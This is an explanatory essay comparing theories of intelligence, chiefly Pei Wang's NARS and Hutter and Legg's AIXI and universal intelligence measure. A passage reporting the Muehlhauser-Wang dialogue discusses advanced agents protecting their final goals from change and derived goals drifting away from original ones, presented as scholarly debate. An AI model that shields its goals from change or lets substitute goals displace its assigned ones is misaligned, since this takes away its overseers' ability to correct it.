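# Whether one theory of intelligence can cover human, artificial and superhuman minds

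## What the question asks

A general theory of intelligence is meant to hold for every intelligent system, whatever it is made of and however capable it is. Psychologists have theories of human intelligence, zoologists have accounts of what particular animals can learn, and computer scientists have theories of particular kinds of program. Researchers disagree about whether a single theory could cover all of these and whether it would still hold for machines far more capable than any person.

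Someone who has never played rummy can hear the rules once, lose a few hands, and play passably by the end of the evening. An ordinary chess program would beat her and everyone else at chess, but it cannot learn rummy, because its programmers built it around one board and one set of legal moves. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 description of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Such a machine would be a superhuman mind, whereas the chess program is superhuman only at chess. A general theory would have to explain why the person can learn rummy, why the chess program cannot, and what, if anything, would be different in kind about Good's machine.

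### Agents, priors and resources

Most theories describe cases like these in the same few terms. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts. Its environment is whatever lies outside it and responds to its actions, and its goal is the outcome its actions work towards. For the rummy player, the environment is the cards and the opponents, and the goal is to be first to clear her hand. Learning is a lasting change in how an agent acts, caused by its experience. A prior is what a system assumes or favours before it has any experience of the case. The novice has many priors, since she knows what a suit is, that the others want to win, and that a face-down card does not change while nobody looks at it. Resources are the time, memory, computation and energy a system can spend on a problem; the novice has perhaps ten seconds a turn and cannot remember every discard.

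In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang describes an agent as a triple ⟨P, S, A⟩, the sequences of everything it has perceived (P), its internal states (S) and its actions (A). The notation helps distinguish the different things people can mean when they call a machine "intelligent like us". A faithful simulation of a brain would match a person in all three sequences. A program that passes Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, has to match only in P and A. More loosely, a machine and a person can be alike in the function F that turns a whole history of perception into a history of action, A = F(P), even if their perceptions and actions differ. An octopus shares neither our senses nor our behaviour, so a theory that covers both octopuses and people must be based on something abstract, such as F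 or the set of problems that a system can solve.

### Four things a theory might supply

Someone who offers a theory of all minds may be offering any of these:

- a definition, which settles which systems count as intelligent;
- an ideal standard, which describes the best possible behaviour, whether or not any physical system could achieve it;
- a mechanism, the process by which a system produces its behaviour;
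- a scale, which ranks systems as more or less intelligent.

Success at one does not bring the others, as flight shows. "Sustained movement through the air without support from the ground" is a serviceable definition that covers swifts, hummingbirds and airliners, but they don't share one mechanism, since birds flap and an airliner has rigid wings and engines. The definition doesn't rank them either. A swift can stay up for months, a hummingbird can fly backwards, and an airliner can carry hundreds of people. Aerodynamic theory provides an ideal standard of a kind, the least drag that a flat wing of a given span can have when lifting a given load at a given speed, but an engineer who knows that figure still has to find a wing that comes near it.

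The same gaps occur with minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He deliberately specifies no mechanism, and in the passage that *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, he says the definition is noncommittal about implementation. Chess has an ideal standard that nobody can use. Every position has a best move, but finding it by working backwards from all the ways the game can end would involve far too many positions for any computer. AIXI, the ideal agent of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is similarly unattainable. Chess ratings are a scale without a mechanism. Officials compute them from results alone, and could put a grandmaster and a program on one list even though the two choose their moves by different processes.

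Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that being able to compare things does not mean being able to measure them on a scale, because the property may have no natural unit and some pairs may have no ranking. The rummy novice and the chess program are such a pair. Each beats the other at one game, and nobody can say which is more intelligent overall without first deciding how much each game counts.

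Intelligence is hard to define, even before asking whether one theory can cover every kind of mind. Wang borrows four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set for a definition of probability: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for research, and simplicity. Similarity is hard to achieve because the definition must include ordinary people without depending on human biology or history, which would rule out non-human intelligence from the start. If the definition is too loose, it includes a program that sorts lists alphabetically. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) proposes one definition for human, artificial and biological intelligence, starting from a property of analogy. But it acknowledges that other methods of evaluation may be necessary where machines substantially exceed people at specific tasks, so the definition does not come with a complete scale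 for measuring intelligence.

Wang also uses flight as an example, remarking that "to fly" and "to fly as a bird" are different engineering goals, and that an engineer who confuses them will reject good designs. A 1987 reply to the philosopher John Searle, *Artificial Intelligence: Building Birds Out of Beer Cans*, sought a definition of the field on the model of aerodynamics, with general laws for "man and machines". Finding such laws is more ambitious than defining a field. Birds and aircraft obey the same laws because they move through the same air, and it is not obvious that minds share a comparable medium. Two candidates are computation and the shortage of resources that every physical system faces.

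### General is not the same as human-level

"General" describes breadth, and "human-level" describes a standard of performance set by one species. The terms often appear together because people are the only clear example of a mind that learns across so many fields, but a single example cannot show that breadth and human-level performance always occur together. A system might learn every subject that people can, but slowly and badly, which would make it general but weaker than a person. The chess program is narrower than a person but stronger at chess. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls systems "savant" when they are superhuman in restricted applications but far below people elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* recounts how Schneider uses these systems to argue against the common assumption that AI moves along one line from narrow systems to human-level ones to superintelligence.

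People are not the upper limit of generality. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues this using Hutter's theory, which describes full mathematical generality, a standard that humans fall well short of. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and any claim about it needs a scope, the set of tasks or environments over which a system is judged. *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025) defines a theory as comprehensive if it covers everything in some natural maximal domain, but notes that the domain itself has to come from somewhere else. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, based his on people when he predicted in 1958 that machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Hutter's range is vastly larger. Two theories can therefore both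 be described as general and still differ more in scope than in anything else.

The "g factor" from psychology adds further confusion. It inspired the idea of artificial general intelligence, according to Wang's web page *Artificial General Intelligence*. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that the psychologist Charles Spearman gave this name to the positive correlation between different mental abilities, meaning that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. But g describes differences among humans. It does not by itself explain what separates all humans from chimpanzees, and it is no guide to whether abilities would be correlated in a machine.

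### How the question arose

The founders of AI assumed the answer was yes, or something close to it. In 1955 John McCarthy and colleagues proposed a summer workshop on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could "in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. Large projects that followed, including the General Problem Solver and Japan's Fifth Generation computers, missed their goals. Most researchers then turned to separate problems such as vision, planning or game playing, where they could prove theorems and measure progress. According to Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, cognitive science also narrowed its aims, so neither field continued to study intelligence as a single subject.

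A small group of researchers went on treating AI as one problem, which they believed nobody would solve by bundling special-purpose programs. They called their field artificial general intelligence, or AGI. This attitude united them even though, as Wang and Goertzel (2012) write in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the theory of the field, there is "no single widely accepted theory of AGI". Wang and Goertzel chose the plural "foundations" for the book's title for this reason. The researchers also meant something more modest by "general" than the word suggests, a capacity that works in various environments, though not necessarily in all possible ones, and that need not give correct or optimal answers.

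The chapter also roughly sorts the contributors by the level of intelligence they study. Research on human-level intelligence, such as Nick Cassimatis's work on computer models of human thinking, is in the middle. Sam Adams and Steve Burbeck start below that level. They compare the abilities of octopuses with those of people and want AI to climb a "ladder of intelligence" rung by rung through non-human minds. Hutter starts above the human level, with a formal account of ideal rational behaviour that leaves out the messy details of the human mind. A theory of every mind would have to cover all three levels and treat the octopus and the ideal agent as cases of the same thing.

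Wang and Goertzel belong to the community they describe, and each has his own competing theory. Their report is good evidence that people who wanted a general theory had not agreed on one, but it does not show that such a theory is impossible, since people in a young field would also be likely to disagree. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) still finds no consensus on how to interpret the word "intelligence".

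### Three positions

One view is that the same principles govern animals, people and machines, and that a superhuman mind would differ only in its knowledge and resources. McCarthy wrote in 1988, in a passage Wang quotes, that the methods for achieving goals depend on the problem, and that a person, a Martian and a program would all need much the same methods. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang calls for a theory that describes natural intelligence and that engineers can use to build artificial intelligence. The strongest version of this view is realism about intelligence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes realism as the claim that one universal computational process constitutes intelligence in all systems, whereas pluralists deny any common measure.

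The implications of this position for superhuman minds depend on how it defines intelligence. Wang observes that if intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines can surpass people and continue to improve, since nobody has seen a limit to the growth of that set. If intelligence is a set of principles, a more powerful machine still runs on principles that its builders understood, and Wang concludes that it would remain comprehensible. That conclusion seems too quick, because a person can know exactly how a chess program searches without knowing why it gave up a bishop. One theory might therefore hold for every mind without helping us much to predict what the most capable ones will do.

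**A theory of intelligence might cover only minds of roughly human scope.** In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) asks whether human general intelligence would extend to every possible task in the universe. If it is an instance of some universal intelligence, copying the brain may be the shortest way to find the general algorithm. If it is instead a broad but ad hoc ability, good for the tasks that matter to people and little else, then AI research and its measurements have a human frame of reference built in. A theory could then be substantive and still not apply to minds outside that frame.

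Wang answers this sort of view by arguing that people already speak sensibly of animal, collective and extraterrestrial intelligence, and so have accepted a general concept with special cases. This shows that the word applies widely, but not that the same laws hold in every case. People also call steel, tea and arguments strong without expecting one theory to explain all three.

**All minds might share a few thin principles but need different detailed theories in different regimes.** A regime is a range of capability or resources within which the same principles hold. Flight is again a fair comparison. The basic equations of moving air apply to both a gnat and a supersonic jet, but air's viscosity affects the gnat far more, and only the jet makes shock waves, so the working theories of the two have little in common. Similarly, a few principles might hold for everything that pursues goals,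 with separate theories for creatures that must guess quickly and machines that can search a billion possibilities first.

A theory broad enough to cover all these minds may be too general to be useful. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of AGI, defended a definition of intelligence as the capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve one's goals. The definition covered both AIXI and NARS, the reasoning system that Wang builds. Wang replied that the two differ so fundamentally that a notion covering both may yield no "non-trivial conclusion". Muehlhauser thought it yielded at least one, namely that advanced agents of very many designs would have reason to protect their final goals from change, because an agent that keeps a goal is more likely to act on it later. Wang disagreed, arguing that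 the goals of any system that adapts will shift with its experience. They did not settle the question, but it concerned something a machine could turn out to do or not do, so Muehlhauser's principle could be proved wrong and therefore has at least some content.

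## Wang's theory: intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang rejected Muehlhauser's broad definition in favour of a narrower one he had been developing since the 1990s. He defines intelligence as a system's ability to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it already knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has what it needs, chiefly time, to run that procedure. A pocket calculator has both for long division, whereas someone looking for a flat in an unfamiliar city has neither, because no procedure reliably finds the best flat and another tenant may take a good one the same day.

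Wang turns the shortage into three conditions: the system must be finite, work in real time and be open to new problems. By finite, Wang means that the system has to manage its own limits, not just that it has limited speed and memory, as every physical machine does. When a disk is full, he points out in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the user decides what to delete. Working in real time means that a task can arrive at any moment and that its solution loses value with delay. An ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds usually gives no answer after two and no better answer after seven. Openness means that nobody restricts in advance what people may tell the system or ask of it, as long as the message comes in a form it can take in. The system has to respond sensibly even when new information contradicts what it already holds or a task is beyond its skills.

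Openness makes the definition stricter than saying that all minds have limits. A limited system could refuse every task it cannot do perfectly, and then its limits would never matter. Wang uses this point to distinguish his theory from Herbert Simon's earlier work on bounded rationality.

Wang argues that a system can solve a problem and still have lacked knowledge and time, because the shortage exists when the task arrives, before the system has worked out what to do. The condition also describes a system's overall situation, so an intelligent system can still do many easy things by routine.

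Under these conditions no answer is guaranteed to be correct, since the future may differ from the past and the system has no time to consider every possibility. Adaptation means using past experience to predict what will happen and to divide limited resources among the demands on them. The attempt counts even if it fails. A shopkeeper who stocks umbrellas because the last four Aprils were wet has adapted, even if this April turns out dry. Adaptation also has to happen within one system's lifetime, so evolution doesn't count. In evolution, genetic changes arise without regard to experience and selection comes afterwards.

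Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, considers this the most important definition of intelligence so far, mainly because it puts the handling of novelty at the centre. This is praise from a frequent collaborator of Wang's, but Thórisson also finds "adaptation" too loose a word, since even sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. Thórisson would require that the adaptation be "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the system or somebody else can put arbitrary conditions on it. For example, a person can decide or be told to wash the dishes without breaking any, or to wash them before noon, but nobody can give natural selection an instruction like that. This requirement would exclude an animal that learned from experience but could never take on a new goal, which Wang's definition would include.

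### Learning counts and skill does not

Wang calls a system instinctive if its abilities stay fixed, however impressive they are. In *A General Theory of Intelligence* he puts conventional computer programs and most animals in this class. The chess program from the previous section also belongs there, because it will play its thousandth game exactly as well as its first.

Wang expresses the difference between skill and intelligence with two quantities. S(t) is a system's score on some broad set of problems at time t, and S′(t) is the rate at which that score is rising. Suppose a program scores 90 on its first day and 90 a hundred days later, while a robot goes from 10 to 40. The program's S′ averages zero and the robot's averages 0.3 points a day. Wang would call the robot intelligent and the program merely skilled, although the program had the higher score throughout.

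Wang thinks people mix up what someone can do with how well they learn because the two usually go together in humans. Babies start with similar abilities, so a ten-year-old who can do more than other ten-year-olds has probably learned faster. That is why an IQ test, which measures what someone can do, also indicates something about how well they learn. Engineers can give a machine almost any starting score, so its score on a given day doesn't show how well it learns.

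Wang accepts that an instinctive system is usually simpler and more efficient than an intelligent one where nothing changes, and that neither does well where everything changes at random. Intelligence is worth having between these extremes, in a world that changes slowly enough for past experience to be of some use.

However, a fast learner in a small world will eventually learn everything it can there, and its S′ will fall to zero even though its mechanism has not changed. Wang could reply that the intelligence lies in the mechanism and that S′ is only a sign of it. He does treat S′ as roughly constant for a system such as his own, because the built-in way of learning hardly changes. But then an S′ of zero cannot show that a system lacks intelligence, and an observer would have to look inside the system or move it somewhere new to find out.

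Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree that coping with insufficient knowledge and resources is a mark of intelligence, but want skill to count for more. They imagine a "Fragile Genius", a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but cannot reliably get fed or dressed. The composer adapts badly to shortage, yet most people would call them intelligent. They add that most of us are in a similar position, since few people could find food or build a shelter without culture and technology.

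The composer is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Nobody has a procedure for writing a great symphony, so the composer must cope with insufficient knowledge every time, though only in music. The example is better evidence that adaptation can be narrow, and that Wang's definition needs a scope before anyone can use it to compare two systems. Crosby and Shevlin's other example, the "Resilient Expert", has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short. They illustrate it with the honeybee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun, polarised light and a record of its own speed and direction. Wang can claim part of this case too, because a bee has to learn the landmarks around its own hive. He would have more trouble with an expert that had plenty of knowledge and resources in every field, as a superhuman mind might.

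### Animals, groups and aliens

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang applies the same distinction to animals. He calls behaviour intelligent if the individual learned it and instinctive if the individual inherited it, however complex the behaviour is. Wang expects every intelligent system to build rough causal links from past experience and use them to predict, and he treats conditioning as a simple case of this. A dog that has often heard a bell before its dinner, for example, begins to salivate at the bell. He sets aside features that seem to belong to biology. People find some skills very hard to acquire after a certain age, but a computer does not have to grow up and need not have that restriction.

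Wang classes most animals as instinctive, but elsewhere writes that every animal works with insufficient knowledge and resources. Both can be true if an animal can lack knowledge and resources without adapting to that lack. For example, a worm with fixed reflexes doesn't know enough about its surroundings, but it behaves as though its reflexes were all it needed.

A group can also count as one system with its own goals, actions and knowledge. Its behaviour often differs from both the sum and the average of its members' behaviour. An airline that rewrites its procedures after a crash has learned something, and may retain it after everyone who worked there at the time has retired.

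Alien intelligence would be a purer test of the theory, since an alien need not share our bodies, history or abilities. Wang thinks it would be ridiculous to judge an alien's intelligence by whether it could pass for human in conversation. He would check whether it could adapt to an environment that was new to it. Observers would have to see its behaviour change, because an alien that does well on its first day on Earth may have learned quickly or may come from a species that evolved somewhere similar.

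In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2020) objects that Wang set out to define AI but defined only intelligence, artificial or otherwise. That breadth is useful in a theory of all minds, but it also means the theory predicts very little about any particular mind. Dogs, airlines and aliens would all behave in ways that depend on their experience, but the theory doesn't specify what they would do, how well, or by what process.

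### How NARS reasons

Wang does propose a process for machines. He and his colleagues have spent decades developing a computer program called the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, which they made open source in 2008. NARS starts with few skills. Its designers supply a logic and a way of dividing up time and memory, and it learns most of the rest from experience.

Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018), in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, describe its memory as a network of concepts. The basic link between two concepts is inheritance, so that "robin → bird" means roughly that a robin is a type of bird. "Bird → [flyable]" means that birds can fly. NARS attaches two numbers to every such statement, which together record how far its experience supports the statement. If w is the total amount of evidence, w⁺ is the positive part of it and k is a positive constant, then

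frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence compares the evidence so far with what the total would be after k more pieces had come in. Suppose that the statement is "birds can fly", that each bird the system observes is one piece of evidence, and that k = 1:

| Birds that flew | Birds observed | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
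| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.9 | about 0.909 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Nine birds in ten and nine hundred in a thousand give the same frequency, but one more observation would hardly change it after a thousand birds. After ten, it could fall to 9/11 (about 0.82) or rise to 10/11 (about 0.91). The width of that range is always 1 minus the confidence. Confidence never reaches 1, because w is smaller than w + k however many birds the system observes. Every statement about the world therefore stays open to revision, which is why Wang calls the system non-axiomatic.

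NARS can combine two statements that share a concept in several ways. From "robins are birds" and "birds can fly", it deduces that robins can fly. From "robins are birds" and "robins can fly", it concludes by induction that birds can fly. From "robins can fly" and "birds can fly", it concludes by abduction that robins are birds. The same abductive pattern would lead to the false conclusion that bats are birds, since bats can fly too. NARS accepts induction and abduction but gives their conclusions less confidence, because each such step supplies at most one piece of evidence. With k = 1, this limits the confidence to 0.5.

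Another rule, revision, merges evidence from separate sources. If one source reports that 9 birds in 10 flew, and another, from an island with many penguins, reports 2 in 10, the merged record is 11 in 20. The frequency drops to 0.55, while the confidence rises to 20/21, or about 0.95. It rises even though the sources disagree, because confidence measures only the amount of evidence.

NARS can't apply these rules to everything it knows, so it has to choose. It repeats a short cycle:

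1. It picks a concept at random, with better odds for concepts that have a higher priority.
2. From that concept it picks one task and one belief in the same way. A task is a new piece of information, a question or a goal.
3. It carries out one step of inference with the pair.
4. It adjusts the priorities of the concept, the task and the belief according to how useful the step was.
5. It stores the new tasks that seem worth keeping, or reports a result to the user.

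Suppose a user asks whether robins can fly. In the concept "robin", NARS may combine the question with its belief that robins are birds and derive a new question, whether birds can fly. That question moves to the concept "bird", where it may wait behind other tasks before NARS matches it with a belief that answers it. The same question asked next week may take another route, because the priorities and beliefs will have changed. Wang argues that attention and forgetting both result from this way of sharing resources, without a separate mechanism for either.

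Wang reports that NARS reproduces several well-known errors of human reasoning, and he thinks such errors are inevitable in any system that adapts with insufficient knowledge and resources. If he is right, a superhuman mind should make them too, at least on problems that strain its knowledge or resources, and this prediction could be tested. NARS has also had some practical use. In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang lists projects at Cisco and at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that combined it with other techniques. But Wang, Liu and Dougherty described many of its human-like features as preliminary and considered research on general AI still far from its goal. So NARS is evidence that engineers can build a system based on Wang's definition. It is much weaker evidence that brains work this way, and Wang doesn't regard it as the only possible mechanism.

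### Language models

Large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text, came from a different tradition. In *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, written after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Wang accepts that ChatGPT has some relevance to AGI if "general" means able to solve every problem that people can solve. NARS is meant to be general in a different sense, in that it should try any problem it meets, with no guarantee of success.

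Wang also argues there that ChatGPT does not really reason. Anyone who knows that A is B and that B is C can infer that A is C, whatever the letters stand for. ChatGPT drew such inferences well in some cases and got confused in others, often depending on how much training data it had on the subject. Wang concluded that it was imitating the way people talk when they reason. But the same argument would show that people do not really reason, because they are uneven in the same way. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, most people fail to correctly test a rule about letters and numbers, but many more succeed when a rule of the same form concerns something familiar, such as who may drink alcohol.

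In *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, Wang (2025) distinguishes a rule of inference that is part of how a system works from a statement the system has learned, such as "lightning is followed by thunder". NARS has its inference rules built in. A language model can learn a description of a logical rule, but Wang thinks this will be one more learned statement, which the model will apply less reliably than a built-in rule. He grants that language models solve many reasoning problems, though without a "reasoning mechanism" in the traditional sense.

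Wang's forecast of what language models could do was wrong. In the ChatGPT essay, he thought such a system was probably no use for problems beyond the current human consensus, but AI systems built on language models have since solved open problems in mathematics. This mistake doesn't refute his definition of intelligence, because results don't count towards intelligence under that definition. Wang would therefore have to call a system instinctive if it had stopped learning, even if it could outdo every living mathematician.

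It is not clear whether language models stop learning once training ends. The numbers inside a model usually stay fixed after that, which seems to put it with the calculator. But if a user explains an invented card game, the model will play by the new rules for the rest of the conversation, so its behaviour depends on its experience, though perhaps only for an hour. Wang's definition doesn't settle this case because it doesn't specify how long a change must last or how deep it must go.

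### When knowledge and resources are enough

Would the theory still hold for a mind with far more knowledge and computing power than any person? *A General Theory of Intelligence* quotes Hutter and Shane Legg, who think a definition of intelligence shouldn't mention resource limits. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, they write, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Wang replies that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system doesn't necessarily come to resemble an unlimited one as it gains resources. He therefore rejects AIXI, which assumes unlimited computation, as the standard that real minds approach.

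The best argument for Wang's theory is that any physical machine is finite and new problems keep arriving. Thórisson observes that even an hour's walk through a city involves so many interacting details that nobody could work out all the answers beforehand and store them. A faster mind would handle the walk more easily, but it would probably also take on harder tasks, such as running the city's traffic or forecasting its economy. If it had rivals of similar ability, each would be part of the others' environment, and none could easily predict the rest. A mind with more resources would then face larger problems, and its resources would fall as far short as before.

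For a fixed task, however, resources can become sufficient. The standard example is checkers. For decades, checkers programs had to judge positions by rules of thumb because they couldn't search to the end of the game. In 2007, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved by computation that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A program that uses their results cannot lose from the opening position, so it has nothing left to learn if its users only want it not to lose. Wang writes in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that a system with enough knowledge and resources for its goals has no need to adapt. A problem like checkers therefore stops requiring intelligence once somebody solves it, because computation is then enough.

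The shortage in Wang's definition is therefore relative to what a system's tasks require, so a superhuman mind can still face it. A superhuman mind that stayed open to new problems would still fall under the theory, but one with modest, fixed goals might not. It could learn everything relevant to those goals and then carry on by routine, and Wang would have to say that it stopped being intelligent once it had finished learning. This case generalizes the Resilient Expert, and Crosby and Shevlin think it reasonable to imagine a system with ample knowledge and resources in every domain that would still qualify as intelligent.

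Between these extremes, the theory could remain true but explain less and less. If a mind had sufficient knowledge and resources for 99 of every 100 tasks it met, Wang's principles would describe how it handled the remaining one, and ordinary computer science would describe the rest. The rare tasks might still matter most, since they would include everything the mind had yet to discover. But most of what the mind did might not look like adaptation.

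### What Wang says about superhuman intelligence

Wang had written that the kind of AGI Muehlhauser described, systems that match or exceed people in virtually all fields, would never be built. In their 2012 dialogue, Muehlhauser asked whether Wang thought humans were already close to a natural ceiling on an agent's ability to achieve its goals. Wang discussed safety in his next letter and did not answer the question.

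Six years later, Wang, Liu and Dougherty came closer to an answer by separating a system's skills and beliefs from the built-in mechanism by which it acquires them. They reserve the word "intelligence" for the mechanism. In their account, skills have no upper limit. They expect that an AGI could exceed people in total problem-solving ability, though not on every task, because it would have different senses, a different body and different experience. But they hypothesize that intelligence has an upper bound "not much higher than the human-level". A mind above that level would need a completely different way of thinking that served adaptation better. They say they cannot rule this out but have seen no solid evidence for it. They also don't believe anyone could build a system whose skill and rate of learning both grew exponentially, as believers in a technological "singularity" expect. By 2022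 Wang was a little firmer, and wrote that he did not consider such a system a realistic possibility.

The hypothesis of an upper bound doesn't follow from the rest of the theory. Even if S′ stays roughly constant for a given system, as Wang claims, that constant could be arbitrarily large. Two copies of NARS, one on a laptop and the other on a computer a million times faster, would follow the same principles, but the second could learn in a day what took the first thousands of years. Wang could say that they were equally intelligent because they shared a mechanism, but he also writes that a version of NARS that uses time and memory more efficiently is more intelligent, so speed of learning seems to matter to him.

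Groups are a second difficulty. Wang, Liu and Dougherty complain that the evidence for accelerating growth never concerns a single system that improved itself. But Wang counts a community as a system, and the scientific community learns far faster now than it did in 1600, largely because its members invented journals, statistics and computers. The community raised its own rate of learning without any change in its members' brains, though this falls short of unlimited exponential growth.

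Wang's view that a more powerful machine would remain comprehensible is also hard to reconcile with NARS itself. Wang, Liu and Dougherty explain that nobody can accurately predict from its design alone how NARS will process a task, since the result also depends on all of the system's past experience. An observer of a superhuman NARS would need to know its whole history and have time to work through the consequences.

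Its goals could change as well. NARS starts with no goals of its own. It receives some from its designers or users, derives others from those goals, and treats each derived goal independently of the one it came from. A robot told to keep a garden healthy might derive the goal of collecting water, which could in time outweigh the original goal. Wang therefore doubts that an advanced machine would protect its original goals, and thinks its upbringing would matter more to its safety than its initial design.

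Muehlhauser, by contrast, thought that the more knowledge and resources a machine had, the more confident we could be that it would achieve its final goals. If a superintelligent machine's only goal were to finish the video game *Super Mario Bros* within half an hour, he was fairly sure that it would. The two positions conflict less than either man suggested. In the dialogue, Wang says that goals drift because a system without enough knowledge and resources to work out everything its goals imply will pursue substitutes that only roughly serve them. A mind with more time and knowledge could check those substitutes against its original goals. So even on Wang's premises, this source of drift should weaken as a mind's resources catch up with its tasks, and Muehlhauser's prediction should become more reliable.

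## Hutter and Legg's theory: an ideal agent and a universal measure

Wang's theory applies to minds that run short of knowledge and time. Marcus Hutter started instead with an agent that has unlimited computing power but knows nothing about the world it will face. In 2000 he published a formula for how such an agent should act, and called the agent AIXI. He and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, then used the formula to derive an intelligence scale for every possible agent. Wang denies that AIXI is intelligent, because it has no shortage to adapt to. If Hutter and Legg are right, AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible, and animals, people and machines all fall short of it.

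### How AIXI chooses an action

At each turn, AIXI acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is the dollar that the player keeps after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, but a good player who noticed that the coins were biased would switch. Rewards let a tester set a goal without using language, as treats do in training a dog.

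On each turn AIXI goes through four steps:

1. It considers every computable environment, meaning every environment whose behaviour, including the odds of any chance events, some program could reproduce.
2. It gives each environment a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight.
3. It updates the weights on its experience by Bayes' rule, so that environments that predicted what happened gain at the expense of those that did not.
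4. It works through all the ways the future could go, averages the reward over all the environments by their current weights, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

The second step is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. People reject it because it is needlessly complicated, and AIXI would give it little weight because a program that computes it is longer.

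Suppose AIXI faces a machine with two buttons and has only two possible descriptions of it left to consider. In the first, the left button always gives a reward, and the shortest program for this is 3 bits long. In the second, which takes 6 bits, the left button gives a reward twice, and after that only the right button does. Real programs would be longer. These lengths give the descriptions weights of 1/8 and 1/64, so AIXI treats the first as eight times as likely. If it presses left twice and is rewarded both times, the ratio stays at eight to one, because both descriptions predicted this. On the third turn, it expects a reward from the left button with probability 8/9 and presses left again. If it gets no reward, the first description's weight drops to zero and AIXI switches to the right button.

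The fourth step matters when a good result takes some preparation. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a little on every turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times what resting would have earned on that turn. An agent that looks only one turn ahead will stay at the bottom forever, whereas AIXI will climb.

### A score for every agent

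Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, or more exactly the rule that determines its next action from its history. Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, as before. The score is therefore an average of the agent's success across all environments in E, with simpler environments given more weight.

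A program that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because chess is only one environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. The learner's score rises if it can remember two turns instead of one, and again if it can plan two turns ahead. AIXI has the highest score because it maximizes the quantity that the formula measures. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score, but thought they might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for handling information from human senses.

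A toy case with three environments and two agents shows how the weights work. The table gives K for each environment in two programming languages.

| Environment | K in language 1 | K in language 2 | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Third | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In language 1 the weights are 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024. Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.5/32 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.241, and B scores about 0.179. A scores higher because the first environment has most of the weight, even though B does far better in the other two. B's large lead in the third adds less than 0.001 to its total.

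In language 2, the first two environments swap weights. A's total falls to about 0.153 and B's rises to about 0.245, so B is now the more intelligent agent, although neither agent has changed.

The measure gives a score to anything that can receive and send signals, including a fly, a person at a keyboard and a program that ignores its input and prints the digits of a number. It does not depend on any particular body, senses or subject matter. Legg and Hutter assume that the world is computable, but they point out that no known law of physics is uncomputable in the relevant sense, and that a close computable approximation would work nearly as well.

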